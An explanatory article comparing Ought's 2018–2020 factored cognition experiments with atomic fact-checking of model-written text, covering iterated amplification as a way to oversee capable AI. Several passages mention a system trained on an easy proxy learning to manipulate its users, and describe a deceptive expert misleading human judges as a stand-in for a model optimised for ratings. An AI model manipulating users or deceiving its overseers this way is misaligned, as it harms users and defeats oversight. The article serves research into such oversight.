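# Why atomic fact-checking worked where factored question-answering experiments struggled

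## What factored cognition claims and how atomic fact-checking works

Factored cognition means splitting a complex thinking task into small subtasks, each done by a person or computer program with little information about the whole task. Ought, a non-profit that researched AI alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend), tested the idea with human participants between 2018 and 2020. The work was slow, and people who judged the same small piece often disagreed.

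Atomic fact-checking is a newer and narrower method. It takes a text, usually one written by a language model such as ChatGPT, and splits it into atomic facts, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information. A person or a program then checks each fact against a source such as Wikipedia. Since 2023, this has become a standard way to measure how accurate a long text is. Both methods split a large job into small ones and combine the results.

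### The hypothesis and its purpose

Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the project's introductory page, explains the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question about a field of physics they have never heard of, and will probably fail. Suppose that person can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy has the same skills and 15 minutes of its own time, but runs so fast that its answer comes back at once. Each copy can also call on 100 copies of its own. Two layers of copies make 10,100 helpers and provide about 2,500 hours of work, although nobody has thought for more than 15 minutes. The question is which tasks, if any, would stay out of reach.

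The factored cognition hypothesis is that workers can do complex thinking tasks well by splitting them into small steps that need no view of the whole. It is meant to hold for such tasks in general, including those that are hard to split. Long multiplication obviously splits this way. A problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook is a much harder case, because a reader normally spends weeks solving the earlier problems and building up concepts first, and it isn't clear how a crowd of workers with 15 minutes each would replace that.

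Alignment researchers cared about the hypothesis because machine learning systems need a training signal, a measure of how well they are doing, and a good one is hard to get for some tasks. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label photographs. But *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) pointed to tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system, which no single person can perform or judge well. Developers who lack a proper signal tend to use something easy to measure instead, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a system trained hard to raise that measure may learn to manipulate its users rather than serve them.

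Their proposal, iterated amplification, builds the missing signal out of smaller ones. A person breaks a hard question into subquestions, passes these to several copies of the current model and combines the answers. The model then trains on the combined answers. This makes it a somewhat better assistant, so each round can handle somewhat harder questions than the last. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A person who cannot secure the whole network can still divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact. The smallest subquestions might ask whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The scheme assumes that people can see how to divide the tasks they are given and that they can do the smallest pieces.

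If both hold, people could supervise systems more able than themselves, since nobody would have to judge more than a small piece. Christiano and colleagues point out that copies of the model working together, however inefficiently, only have to do better than a single copy, because even a small improvement gives the model something to learn from.

Their own experiments used five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written algorithm split the tasks in place of a person. The method learned these tasks nearly as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers. The three researchers acknowledged that the experiments could not show whether people can split messy real tasks, which was the main question. Ought took up that question, and Ought (2018) gave its long-term goal as finding out how far people can solve hard cognitive tasks piecemeal.

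In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider splitting tasks as a way to supervise AI systems that do safety research. They think this helps as long as each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but say it is an open question how far that holds for such research. They add that combining the results is also difficult. Ten papers may each give sound evidence that a model is safe, but if all ten rely on the same unproven assumption, someone who counts them as ten independent reasons will be far too confident.

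Splitting tasks to help human judges had mixed results in a recent trial. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had a model divide oversight tasks into subtasks, fill in the answers it was confident of and leave the rest to human raters. The raters' majority answers were right 64.5% of the time with this help and 62.5% without it. But on the questions the model got wrong when it worked alone, the help lowered the raters' accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8%. The trial is weak evidence about splitting itself, because on the largest of the eight question sets the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so the raters there were mostly reading over its work.

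### Producing an answer and judging one

Factored generation means splitting up the work of producing an answer. Suppose someone wants a list of all the nouns in a long letter. They can cut the letter into sentences, give each sentence to a different person and combine their lists.

Factored evaluation means splitting up the work of judging an answer that someone else has produced. A correctly completed Sudoku puzzle, for example, has the digits 1 to 9 in every row, column and three-by-three box. Twenty-seven people can check a solution by taking one row, column or box each, as long as another person checks that the solver has not changed the printed clues. None of the 27 needs to know how to solve a Sudoku, or even that the digits come from one.

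That last feature makes each check a self-contained subtask, meaning a worker can do it without knowing the larger task it came from. For example, a worker can check whether nine digits include each of 1 to 9 exactly once without knowing anything else, but checking whether a row fits with the rest requires information from outside the row. Most ordinary teamwork isn't self-contained in this way. The people who design a car's brakes know they are working on a car, and they use that knowledge to settle many small questions that nobody has to write down.

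Ought began with generating answers and moved to evaluating them in March 2019. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. If an expert or a trained model can already produce good answers, there is little point in rebuilding that skill from subtasks, and it's enough to tell good answers from bad ones. Judging an answer is also often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Generating an answer to any interestingly complex task also required an enormous tree of subtasks. Finally, in training, a method of judging can be used to tell which of two attempts is better, while a demonstration only shows what a good attempt looks like.

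After splitting a problem into pieces, both methods need an aggregation rule to turn the verdicts on the pieces into a verdict or a score for the whole. The Sudoku needs a weakest-link rule, which rejects the whole if any piece is rejected, because one bad row makes the solution wrong regardless of the other 26 groups. Ought (2020) used such a rule for arguments about film reviews, counting a claim as true only if the judges found every step of the argument for it likely to be valid. The main alternative is to report the share of pieces that passed.

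When judges make mistakes, the choice of rule makes a large difference to how reliable they look. Suppose an answer has five pieces, all sound, and a judge has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting each one, independently of the others. Under the weakest-link rule, the answer passes only if the judge accepts all five pieces, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the score is instead the share of pieces that pass, it will be 90% on average.

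### Checking a two-sentence biography

Atomic fact-checking follows a general procedure called decompose-then-verify, which splits a text into claims, checks each one against evidence and combines the verdicts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) calls it the dominant framework for checking long answers from language models.

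> Ingrid Solheim was a botanist from Bergen. She published a handbook of Arctic mosses in 1904 and died in Tromsø.

The first step is to split the text into atomic facts, which a language model now usually does. The two sentences give five atomic facts. The splitter has to replace "she" with the name, because a checker who sees only "She died in Tromsø" can't tell whom to look up. It also has to include every claim that can be checked and add none. If it wrote "Ingrid Solheim was a famous botanist", the checker would be testing a claim that the biography never made.

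The next step is retrieval, which means fetching passages from a source to check a claim against. For each fact a search tool looks through Wikipedia, say, or the web, and returns the few passages that seem most relevant. The verifier, the person or model that decides whether a claim is supported, then reads the fact beside those passages and marks it. Suppose that the encyclopedia has an article on Solheim and that it gives a different year for the handbook:

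| Atomic fact | What the encyclopedia has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ingrid Solheim was a botanist. | "a Norwegian botanist" | Supported |
| Ingrid Solheim came from Bergen. | "grew up in Bergen" | Supported |
| Ingrid Solheim published a handbook of Arctic mosses. | "her handbook of Arctic mosses" | Supported |
| Ingrid Solheim's handbook of Arctic mosses came out in 1904. | "the handbook appeared in 1907" | Not supported |
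| Ingrid Solheim died in Tromsø. | "died in Tromsø in 1932" | Supported |

Four of the five facts are supported, so the biography scores 80%. This is essentially the score that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced in *FACTSCORE* for biographies written by language models. Other ways of combining the same five verdicts would give different results. A weakest-link rule would reject the whole biography because one fact is unsupported. Scoring by sentence, and passing a sentence only if everything in it is right, would give 50%, even though the only error in the second sentence is a date. Fact-checkers also use different rules. When Magomere and colleagues needed a verdict on a single sentence or short passage, they called it supported only if all of its subclaims were.

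If the article did not mention where Solheim died, it would neither confirm nor contradict the last fact. A checker with only two labels would mark that fact "not supported", and the score would drop to three out of five, or 60%. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses the same three steps of splitting, retrieval and verification, but its verifier labels each claim "True", "False" or "Not known", and unknown claims are left out of the percentage. The biography would then score three out of four, or 75%.

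The five facts are also less independent than they look in the table. If Solheim had never written a handbook, the claim that it exists and the claim about its date would both fail, so one invention would count as two errors. The score also gives every fact the same weight, so a wrong date counts as much as a wrong profession. Leaving out the one thing Solheim was famous for would not lower the biography's score.

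### Why the comparison is uneven

Ought and the fact-checkers attempted different tasks, so it would be unfair to compare their results directly. Most of Ought's early experiments tested general reading and reasoning, with deliberate limits on what each person could read. In the album-review experiments, a judge could read at most 650 characters and had to choose between answers from two experts, one of whom was trying to deceive. The limited context was meant to simulate a future in which AI systems know far more than the people who supervise them. One sample claim from the film-review experiment was that a film "takes a progressive stance on gender relations", which a critic can convey over a whole page without stating it in any one sentence.

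Fact-checkers measure the accuracy of statements that can be looked up. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they consist of specific, checkable statements about people whom Wikipedia covers reasonably well. They warn that their score does not apply to nuanced, open-ended or debatable facts, and that it may not suit text whose human author means to mislead. Ought deliberately set up conditions close to these. It also wanted judges to pick the honest answer consistently against a strong opponent, whereas a fact-checker can misjudge some facts and still give a useful average over hundreds of biographies. Ought described its 2018 experiments as exploratory, meant to refine its methods more than to provide substantial evidence for or against the hypothesis.

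Some of the difference in results may still have a cause worth knowing. There are three main candidates, and more than one could apply.

One possible explanation is the structure of the task. A biography is already close to a list of separate facts, so splitting it up takes little insight, and counting is a reasonable way to combine the verdicts. A question about what a critic thinks of an album has no such obvious divisions. If this explanation is right, more capable workers would still find the album question hard to split.

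Another possible explanation is that the workers differed in ability. Ought reported that the people in its experiments misread questions and texts no matter how well trained they were, whereas atomic fact-checking developed alongside language models that can carry out the same small instruction thousands of times. If this explanation is right, the early tasks could be split, and better workers could do them piece by piece.

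The remaining candidate explanation is access to search. A fact-checking program can fetch the passage that settles a claim, whereas Ought's judges could not search the review and saw only what the experts chose to quote from it. If search explains the difference, a fact-checker without retrieval should do much worse, even with the same facts and the same verifier.

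## Answering questions in pieces: the reading and programming experiments of 2018

Ought's first experiments with groups of people tested factored generation. In late 2018, one group of volunteers answered reading questions on a web app called Mosaic, and a larger group worked on programming puzzles in ten-minute turns in a project called Relay. Until then, according to Ought's *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018), the only tests had been informal, with one person doing the whole breakdown. Such a test is too easy because a person who writes a subquestion and then answers it still remembers what it was for. Ought wanted to gather evidence, without much effort, on how much harder the work gets when each piece goes to someone who hasn't seen the rest.

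### Reading questions in 90-second pieces

Mosaic arranges a question and its subquestions as a tree. Each question has a workspace, a page where one participant can take notes, give an answer or ask subquestions. The subquestions go to other participants, who see only their own workspace and may split the question further. Once the answers come back, someone uses them to answer the question above. A long text won't fit into a question, so participants can instead pass on a pointer, a link that the next person opens only if needed.

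Suppose the text is a page from a novel, and the question is how the narrator's opinion of her uncle changes. The person who gets this question has no time to read the page, so they might ask one participant what the narrator thinks of her uncle in the opening paragraph and another what she thinks of him in the last. Someone with both answers can then pick the printed option that fits. But if the opening paragraph calls the uncle only "he", a participant who sees nothing else may not know whom the question is about, much as a fact-checker can't look up "She died in Tromsø" without knowing who "she" is.

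Ought held seven one-hour sessions, about one a week. Each had 7 to 10 participants, who came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that works on AI alignment) and similar organisations. Together they spent about 50 hours, including some time discussing strategy. Six of the seven sessions used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Every session except the last had a time limit, generally 90 seconds per workspace.

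Ought estimated that a question which takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least 1 to 2 hours when a group answered it in pieces, or roughly twelve times as long. Ought did not say whether this was elapsed time or total labour. If it was elapsed time, with several people working at once, the total labour was higher still. In the second session the participants attempted five questions in an hour, so even ten people could have given each question no more than two hours of labour on average. The groups finished only a few of the questions they tried. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time, but none of the seven sessions tested that.

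Some of the delay came from running the system. Ought had expected a human manager to assign the pieces, but this was too difficult, so a developer had to write a scheduler that kept two people from working in the same workspace at once and made sure subquestions were finished before the questions that depended on them. Participants also had to agree on how to use the system. Each workspace had a time budget that its user could use or pass down to subquestions, and the group never settled whether someone who saw no good use for the remaining time should use it anyway or give it back.

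Ought came to think that the time limit was a mistake. A ninety-second limit forces people to split a question, since nobody can do much alone in that time, but it also rushes them, and a rushed reader may fail at a piece that a calm one would manage. Ought's alternative was to limit the text going into and out of each workspace, for example to 400 characters each way, or about 70 words. Participants can then think for as long as they like but still can't read a whole passage, so each has only a narrow view of the problem, which is what the hypothesis is about. Ought used a limit of this kind in the experiments on judging answers that it turned to in 2019.

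Ought also reduced the total amount of work by adding "oracles", participants with full background information and no limits. Many branches of a large tree are tasks that a participant could obviously do, such as finding the paragraph where a character first appears, so watching someone do them teaches nothing. The oracles answered these branches directly and left the doubtful ones to everybody else, which made it feasible to work through an interesting question within an hour. But it also made a success weaker evidence, because the experimenters had assumed that the oracles' branches could be done in pieces, and even an obvious-looking branch might have gone wrong.

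### Programming in ten-minute turns

In Mosaic, people have to build a tree. Ben Goldhaber, a contractor at Ought, built Relay to see how people would divide the work without that requirement. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the iterated amplification paper, had proposed the idea as a game.

The first player had ten minutes to work on a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems, writing notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. A new player then took over both. The chain ended when a player's program produced the right answer, which the website can confirm. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. There are more than 190 million, so a player needs some mathematical insight to count them without listing them all, as well as working code. Goldhaber estimated that one of the players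 working alone would take 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle, and expected the relay to be much slower.

Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers volunteered and started 40 puzzles. They worked for about 48 hours in total and solved four. (These figures come from the later of two accounts, published in 2020. Ought at first reported 98 people and about 47 hours, with the same four solutions.)

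Four out of 40 is a worse score than the players deserved. Ought's first count was 281 turns, which is an average of seven per puzzle, or 70 minutes. A single person might well have needed that long, before any allowance for the cost of changing hands. Only 25 of the puzzles had chains of more than five people, so the other 15 got 50 minutes at most. Some of the unsolved chains came quite close:

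| Puzzle | Length of chain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | Solved, with each player building on the work so far |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | Unsolved, after significant progress on the mathematics |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | An answer that was wrong by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | Unsolved, probably because of one faulty line of code |

The longest chain of players was writing a program to count numbers such as 9876543210, which contain every digit and in which neighbouring digits always differ by one. The program had to track which digits it had already used, and it did this with a row of yes-or-no marks. One line wrongly set the mark for a number's first digit to "no", so the program would miss the 9 in 9876543210 and leave that number out of the count. The line was still there when the 41st player finished, after nearly seven hours of combined work. The players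 had made substantial progress on the rest of the puzzle, but it was complicated, and a newcomer with ten minutes had little chance of spotting one bad line.

### What slowed the players down

The players lost time in four ways, and splitting the work was not to blame for all of them.

The most obvious problem was the time it took to read what earlier players had written. One player later described opening a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. On a few puzzles, this player spent the whole ten minutes reading and had no time even to restate the problem for the next person.

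This matters much more when turns are short. Suppose a puzzle needs 40 minutes of new work and each newcomer needs 8 minutes to catch up. A ten-minute turn leaves 2 minutes for new work, so the puzzle takes 20 turns. A half-hour turn leaves 22 minutes, so it takes two. If catching up takes the full ten minutes, a chain of ten-minute turns never finishes, and catching up can take longer as the chain grows because the notes tend to get longer. Relay tried only one turn length, so its results don't measure how much dividing programming work slows it in general.

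Handing over work also takes time. To help the group, players had to leave the puzzle in a better state for the next person rather than push it as far as they could, and they tended to need several turns to get used to this. They invented labels and crossed out text to show what others could skip. On one puzzle, about prime numbers in geometric sequences, players spent some entire turns cleaning up the notes.

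The player who had encountered the ten-page document made the most progress when the notes contained a self-contained subtask. One puzzle, for instance, needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without understanding the puzzle. Some work couldn't be separated this way. Tracking down a bug was a typical example, because it often takes knowledge of both the puzzle and the code.

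Inherited errors are a separate problem from slow reading. A player who builds on a stranger's code has to trust it or check it, and ten minutes is rarely enough to check it. Ought found that it helped when players wrote tests for each part of the program as they went. Tests are easy to pass on because the next player can run them without knowing how the part works. In the 41-player chain, one undetected mistake would have made the final number wrong even if the later players' work was good.

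The remaining problem was the players' ability, which had nothing to do with splitting the work. Some volunteers could not have solved these puzzles alone with any amount of time, and would have wasted the same turns however the work was arranged. Ought had no comparison group of similar players working alone, so it could not tell how many of the 36 failures were due to this. In response, it moved to small, regular teams. Goldhaber later said that the cause of the failures was still unclear, and that it might have been the choice of puzzles, the make-up of the teams or the software.

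The Mosaic groups in the reading experiment had the evidence they needed, since an SAT reading question comes with the passage that answers it, but they could not get the right parts of that passage to the right people quickly enough. For this experiment, at least, the lack of a search engine does not explain the failure.

### The argument over what the experiments show

Ought regarded the experiments as exploratory and was reluctant to draw any conclusion about the hypothesis. If pressed, Ought wrote, it would say that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that its participants could learn to answer SAT questions reliably with more practice and time. But they had needed practice on that kind of question, and the experiments had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's co-founder and chief executive,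 later said that the experiments had changed a lot from week to week, and that it would have been a mistake to stop at any one version and scale it up.

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth published a deliberately one-sided attack on the whole approach, warning that it gave his intuitions and not his considered view. He compared the tree of helpers in iterated amplification to an infinitely large bureaucracy. He argued that most people in real bureaucracies are honestly trying to help but still do badly, because coordination and clean boundaries between jobs are scarce.

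Wentworth's evidence came mainly from ordinary business. A company owner who knows what a contract should achieve, working with a lawyer who knows the law, will usually end up with a worse contract than an owner who is also a lawyer. The same goes for a product designer who can't program and an engineer who doesn't understand what the designer wants. For centuries people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, but they have found no general solution. Wentworth accepted that some work, such as work on production lines, splits well. But a plan to align AI by splitting up work would have to split nearly every problem that came up, and one that couldn't be split could spoil the result.

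An engineer who joined the discussion explained why technical work is so often hard to split into separate pieces. On a team building a device with a laser, the best answer to a laser problem is sometimes to change the software, or to notice that the customer never needed the feature. Someone given only the laser problem can't see either option. The engineer said that ten people on such a project therefore spend much of their time explaining things to each other, and that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail completely.

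Wentworth also cited Relay, but his case there is weaker. He had heard from a participant that the notes were mostly useless, that people kept repeating each other's work, and that one person, usually the same one, would eventually ignore the notes and solve the puzzle in a single turn. If that is how most of the four solutions came about, they are not evidence for factored cognition. But the three players who solved Prize Strings did build on each other's work, and several of the unsuccessful chains made steady progress. Wentworth recalled expecting failure when he heard of Ought's plans in the summer of 2019, more than six months after Relay ended. Stuhlmüller objected that Wentworth's piece was intentionally one-sided, which left other people to correct the facts and supply the other side of the argument.

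Some of the idea's defenders had expected Relay to struggle too. Before anyone had played, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah considered one of the harder puzzles, which Shlegeris thought he could probably solve alone in five hours. Shah guessed that a relay would be more than 50 times slower, which comes to about 1,500 turns, and suspected that it would never finish. He was more hopeful about 45-minute puzzles, but thought it plausible that the fifth player would just work out the answer and ignore the other four. Since Shah and Wentworth both expected poor results, they do little to settle which of the two is right about the hypothesis.

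They disagree about whether AI systems would have the same troubles as a company. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that economists attribute much of the waste in organisations to people having different goals, whereas identical copies of one system might all have the same ones. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups where about 20 people shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems. Shah argued that a firm has to train every employee in its procedures, whereas developers could work out an elaborate procedure for one model and every copy would then follow it. Wentworth found this more persuasive, but said that anyone who relies on it ought to be testing such procedures on people already. Relay's players had hardly begun to develop any, as most took part in only a few puzzles.

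The best-known defence of the hypothesis against Ought's results, that the experiments were far too small, predates Wentworth's attack. *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (Harth, 2020) introduced a series of posts that tried to state the hypothesis formally. In the discussion, Harth asked Shah whether iterated amplification could work even if no experiment ever showed people with limited time solving the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read. Shah thought it could. He did not expect a small number of people to manage this without additional tricks, and did not believe Ought had expected it either. In his view, Ought chose very hard tasks because success would support a case for safety, even though failure would not show that the idea was wrong.

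The experiments were far smaller than the trees imagined in theory. If every worker asks two subquestions, a tree 100 levels deep has about 10³⁰ workers. Nobody would run such a tree. Iterated amplification only approximates it, and each round of training adds roughly one level. Mosaic's 50 hours, cut into 90-second pieces, come to at most 2,000 workspaces, shared among all the questions. Ought's thought experiment about the physics question allowed 2,500 hours for one answer.

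Shah's reading of Ought's intentions fits what Ought wrote in July 2018, before the experiments began. Ought planned to put off extensive experiments until its software could reuse people's earlier work. When a workspace exactly matches one that someone has already dealt with, the software repeats what that person did. This can save a lot of work on mechanical tasks. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, used a later prototype to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a very simple programming language. Elkins answered the questions that came up for two short expressions, and Ought reported that the software could then handle every other expression without help, including ones that run forever.

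A passage from a novel offers far fewer repeats, and automating part of a very large tree leaves a lot of work for people. If a question needs a billion steps and software does over 90% of them, people may still have to do close to 100 million. To reduce that further, the software must replace whole branches at a time, which requires a model that can answer new questions. Ought had no such model in 2018, though it later returned to the idea using language models in place of human workers.

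So the defence explains why Ought's failures don't refute the hypothesis, but it proves less than it seems to, because an experiment does not need 10³⁰ workers to test a single round of iterated amplification. In one round, a group only has to do better than one of its helpers would alone, and ten volunteers are enough to test that. The slowness of the Mosaic sessions hardly matters for this test, which depends on whether people with 90 seconds each can together answer questions that a single person with 90 seconds cannot.

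The groups may have done better than one person could in a single turn, since they finished a few questions that normally take 5 to 10 minutes. But Ought did not report how often one person with a single 90-second turn got the answer, and because SAT reading questions have four options, someone guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Relay also lacks this comparison. A player with ten minutes can't guess the answer to a Project Euler puzzle, but a good one might solve it outright, and Wentworth's informant said this usually happened.

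## Judging answers in pieces: the album-review and film-review experiments of 2019 and 2020

Ought's next experiments had a clearer baseline than Mosaic or Relay. Judges had to pick the honest one of two answers or say whether a claim was true, and they could get about half right by guessing.

The experiments followed Ought's move to factored evaluation in March 2019. Ought made the move because judging an answer is often easier than producing one, and because the trees of 2018 had grown far too large. It also explained how the old design had been turning into the new one. The oracles in Mosaic had left only the doubtful branches to the other participants. Somebody has to decide which ones are doubtful, and a natural choice is an adversary who wins by finding a branch that people can't do in pieces. Once experts supply the answers and an adversary looks for weak spots, the main job left for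 people with little context is to judge.

In a talk that June, Stuhlmüller explained the aim with the example of a patient deciding whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. One adviser says that the risks outweigh the benefits, and another says that the surgery will pay for itself within ten years. The patient can't tell which advice is better, but can read a recent clinical trial and tell which of two summaries of it is accurate. Factored evaluation is meant to reduce the hard comparison to easy ones like this through a series of subquestions. Stuhlmüller assumed that the advisers care only about the score the patient gives them, which is roughly the position of a language model trained on people's ratings.

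### One honest expert and one liar

Most of the 2019 experiments were games in which a judge had to say what a reviewer for Pitchfork, a music magazine, thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, or about 110 words. Two experts who had read the whole review each offered an answer. Ought asked one to be as accurate and honest as possible, and the other to trick the judge with an answer that sounded plausible but that anyone who read the full text would clearly see was wrong. The experts could mislead the judge in any way except by inventing a quote or misstating where it came in the review.

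The judge could ask up to six questions before deciding. Every question got one honest reply and one malicious one, so the replies were no more trustworthy than the original answers. Each question therefore started a new game, in which a different judge had to pick the honest reply and could ask more questions. A branch ended when a judge felt able to choose without asking anything.

Stuhlmüller demonstrated the procedure with a Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British plan during the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of ice and wood pulp. The question was whether, according to the article, the plan could have worked. One answer was that the plan had fundamental problems, and the other was that it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. Both answers sound plausible to someone who hasn't read the article.

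The judge asks for the best argument that the plan could have worked, and learns that the makers of the television programme *MythBusters* built a boat out of pykrete. The judge then asks how strong that argument is. One expert calls it strong and the other says that certain facts refute it, so further judges must decide whether those facts are true and whether they would matter. The question at the bottom of the tree is whether the programme's makers doubted that pykrete would work at full scale. One expert quotes a passage about pykrete being bulletproof, and the other quotes a passage in which the makers built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier that way. A judge can choose between the two quotes without knowing anything else about the project, and the choice helps to settle the questions above it.

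This example is easy because one passage in the article settles the dispute. An album review may contain no such passage, since a critic can praise three songs, complain about the production and leave readers to work out the overall opinion from the tone.

By October 2019, more than 60 people were together spending over 150 hours a week on the experiments, about three times the total labour of all seven Mosaic sessions. Even so, Ought reported that it had not yet shown the method worked reliably for reading questions. Its progress update that month does not include a figure for how often the honest answer won.

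One reason was that judging also needs large trees of subquestions. If every judge asks all six questions, two layers contain 42 subquestions and a third adds 216. In what Ought called an extreme example, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions in a single game that lasted over two months and never reached a decision on the original question.

Ought's remedy was a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. The honest and malicious experts agree to follow a single path down the tree, and each accepts the other's answers everywhere else. This can cut the number of judgments from hundreds to a few, but the result then depends on the experts choosing a branch where the malicious answer fails. Someone checking a biography has no informed opponent to point out the worst error, so they have to check every fact. This is feasible because each check takes only one step.

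Ought had also expected participants to develop good ways of questioning the experts as they tried to win, but they mostly didn't. They found tactics that suited the game's rules and the habits of Pitchfork's reviewers. This was reasonable, but of little use to Ought, which wanted methods that would work on other questions too. Ought concluded that a few people needed to work on strategy for long stretches, ideally people with some background in probability and logic.

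One participant, Erol Can Akbaba, devised a strategy called Claim Validation that looks a lot like atomic fact-checking. The judge splits each expert's answer into distinct claims, and the experts then provide evidence for each claim and argue about whose evidence is better. But a fact-checking program gets its evidence from a search tool that isn't designed to favor either verdict, whereas in Ought's game half the evidence came from someone trying to mislead the judge.

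The other strategies relied on the experts. The judge could ask them how likely each answer was to be the better one and which parts of it might be misleading, or ask them what procedure to use to decide and then follow it. William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, and Mati Roy, who helped to run the experiments, suggested making the experts write a complete argument for each answer at the start, in a standard format, so that judges only had to check it. Ought thought that none of these strategies was enough by itself, but its next experiment was similar to the one Saunders and Roy suggested.

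### Film reviews, one step at a time

Ought published the results of that experiment in January 2020. The judges no longer had to think of questions. An expert read a whole film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a true or false claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true. The expert then built a case for the claim, even if it was false, out of subclaims and quotes from the review. Another expert who had read the review chose rebuttal quotes to undermine each step.

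Each argument came in three versions. At depth 0, the judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotes for and against it. At depth 2, several subclaims supported the claim, quotes supported each subclaim, and different judges checked different steps.

In one of the arguments Ought described, the claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached a worldwide audience, although China had banned the film. The expert supported it with four subclaims, so the judges had five steps to check:

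| Step | What the judges had to decide |
|---|---|
| 1 | Do the quotes show that the reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history? |
| 2 | Do the quotes show that the reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism? |
| 3 | Do the quotes show that the reviewer describes a politically charged reception? |
| 4 | Do the quotes show that the reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban? |
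| 5 | If all four subclaims are true, was the reviewer glad that the political statement had spread? |

A judge on step 1 saw one subclaim and a few short quotes, and did not need to know what the subclaim was for. A judge on step 5 saw up to 400 characters of subclaims and up to 200 characters of rebuttal, and had to assume the subclaims were true.

The claim is false. The reviewer was excited that people around the world would see the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The fourth subclaim mentions excitement about the film spreading but doesn't specify which part of the film prompted it. The mistake is therefore in step 5. A careful judge could have found it without seeing the review, but the judges overlooked it. The rebutting expert couldn't point out that the conclusion didn't follow, because rebuttals had to be quotes from the review.

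This tree also differs from a list of atomic facts because the expert split the argument for the claim rather than the claim itself. When a fact-checker splits "She published a handbook of Arctic mosses in 1904", the pieces are parts of the sentence, so if all of them are true, the sentence is true. Ought's subclaims were reasons to believe the claim, so somebody still had to decide whether those reasons were good enough, which was often the hardest decision in the tree.

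At least four people judged each step by giving a probability from 0% to 100%. Ought took a percentile of their estimates, and the step passed if the result was above a chosen threshold. If four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 50th percentile is 25%, the 25th percentile is 17.5% and the 1st percentile is just above 10%. With a low percentile, the result therefore depends mostly on the most sceptical judge. Ought then combined the steps with the weakest-link rule.

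Ought built 51 trees, each about a different review, and analysed the 49 in which every step had at least four judgments. Of these, 24 had true claims and 25 had false ones. The judges made 2,722 judgments, including 1,552 on the 207 steps of the depth-2 arguments.

### How well the judges did

The judges had no useful opinions about the claims beforehand. At depth 0, the median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when participants had to guess, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly.

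Ought cared most about not accepting false claims. For each depth, it looked for the percentile and threshold that accepted as many true claims as possible while at least 80% of the accepted claims were true. These were the results (the figures for depths 0 and 1 cover all 51 trees):

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
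| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

An accuracy of 0.69 is less impressive than it sounds, because slightly more than half of the claims were false and a rule that rejected everything would score 0.51. At depth 0, where the judges had no evidence, the best settings still gave 0.55 by rejecting all but two claims, so 0.55 is a fairer baseline for the other scores than 0.5. At depth 2, where accuracy was 0.69, the method accepted only one false claim but also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

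Ought chose these settings after seeing the results. This tends to flatter a method, because among many combinations of percentile and threshold, some will suit a particular set of 49 trees by luck. The usual safeguard is to choose the settings on some of the data and test them on the rest. Ought did have a threshold from earlier work, but said that the new experiment was too different for it to be of use. It also reported what happened at depth 2 under three other settings, from which one can work out the counts:

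| Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 9 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 12 of 24 | 8 of 25 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 6 of 24 | 4 of 25 | 0.55 |

A threshold of 23% gave 0.69, and raising it to 29% changes the verdict on one tree. Switching from the most sceptical judge to the middle one, and using a higher threshold, removes nearly all of the advantage over depth 0. Ought found that settings rarely combined high accuracy with few accepted false claims.

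The sceptical settings did best because the judges were too trusting. On most steps, the average estimate was above 50%, even when the expert thought the claim or subclaim was false. Some true claims seemed obviously true to everyone, but no false claim seemed obviously false to everyone, so a low estimate was more informative than a high one. However, relying on the lowest estimate puts steps with more judges at a disadvantage. Some steps had four judges and others had more, and a step with ten judges is more likely to get one very low estimate than an equally sound step with four.

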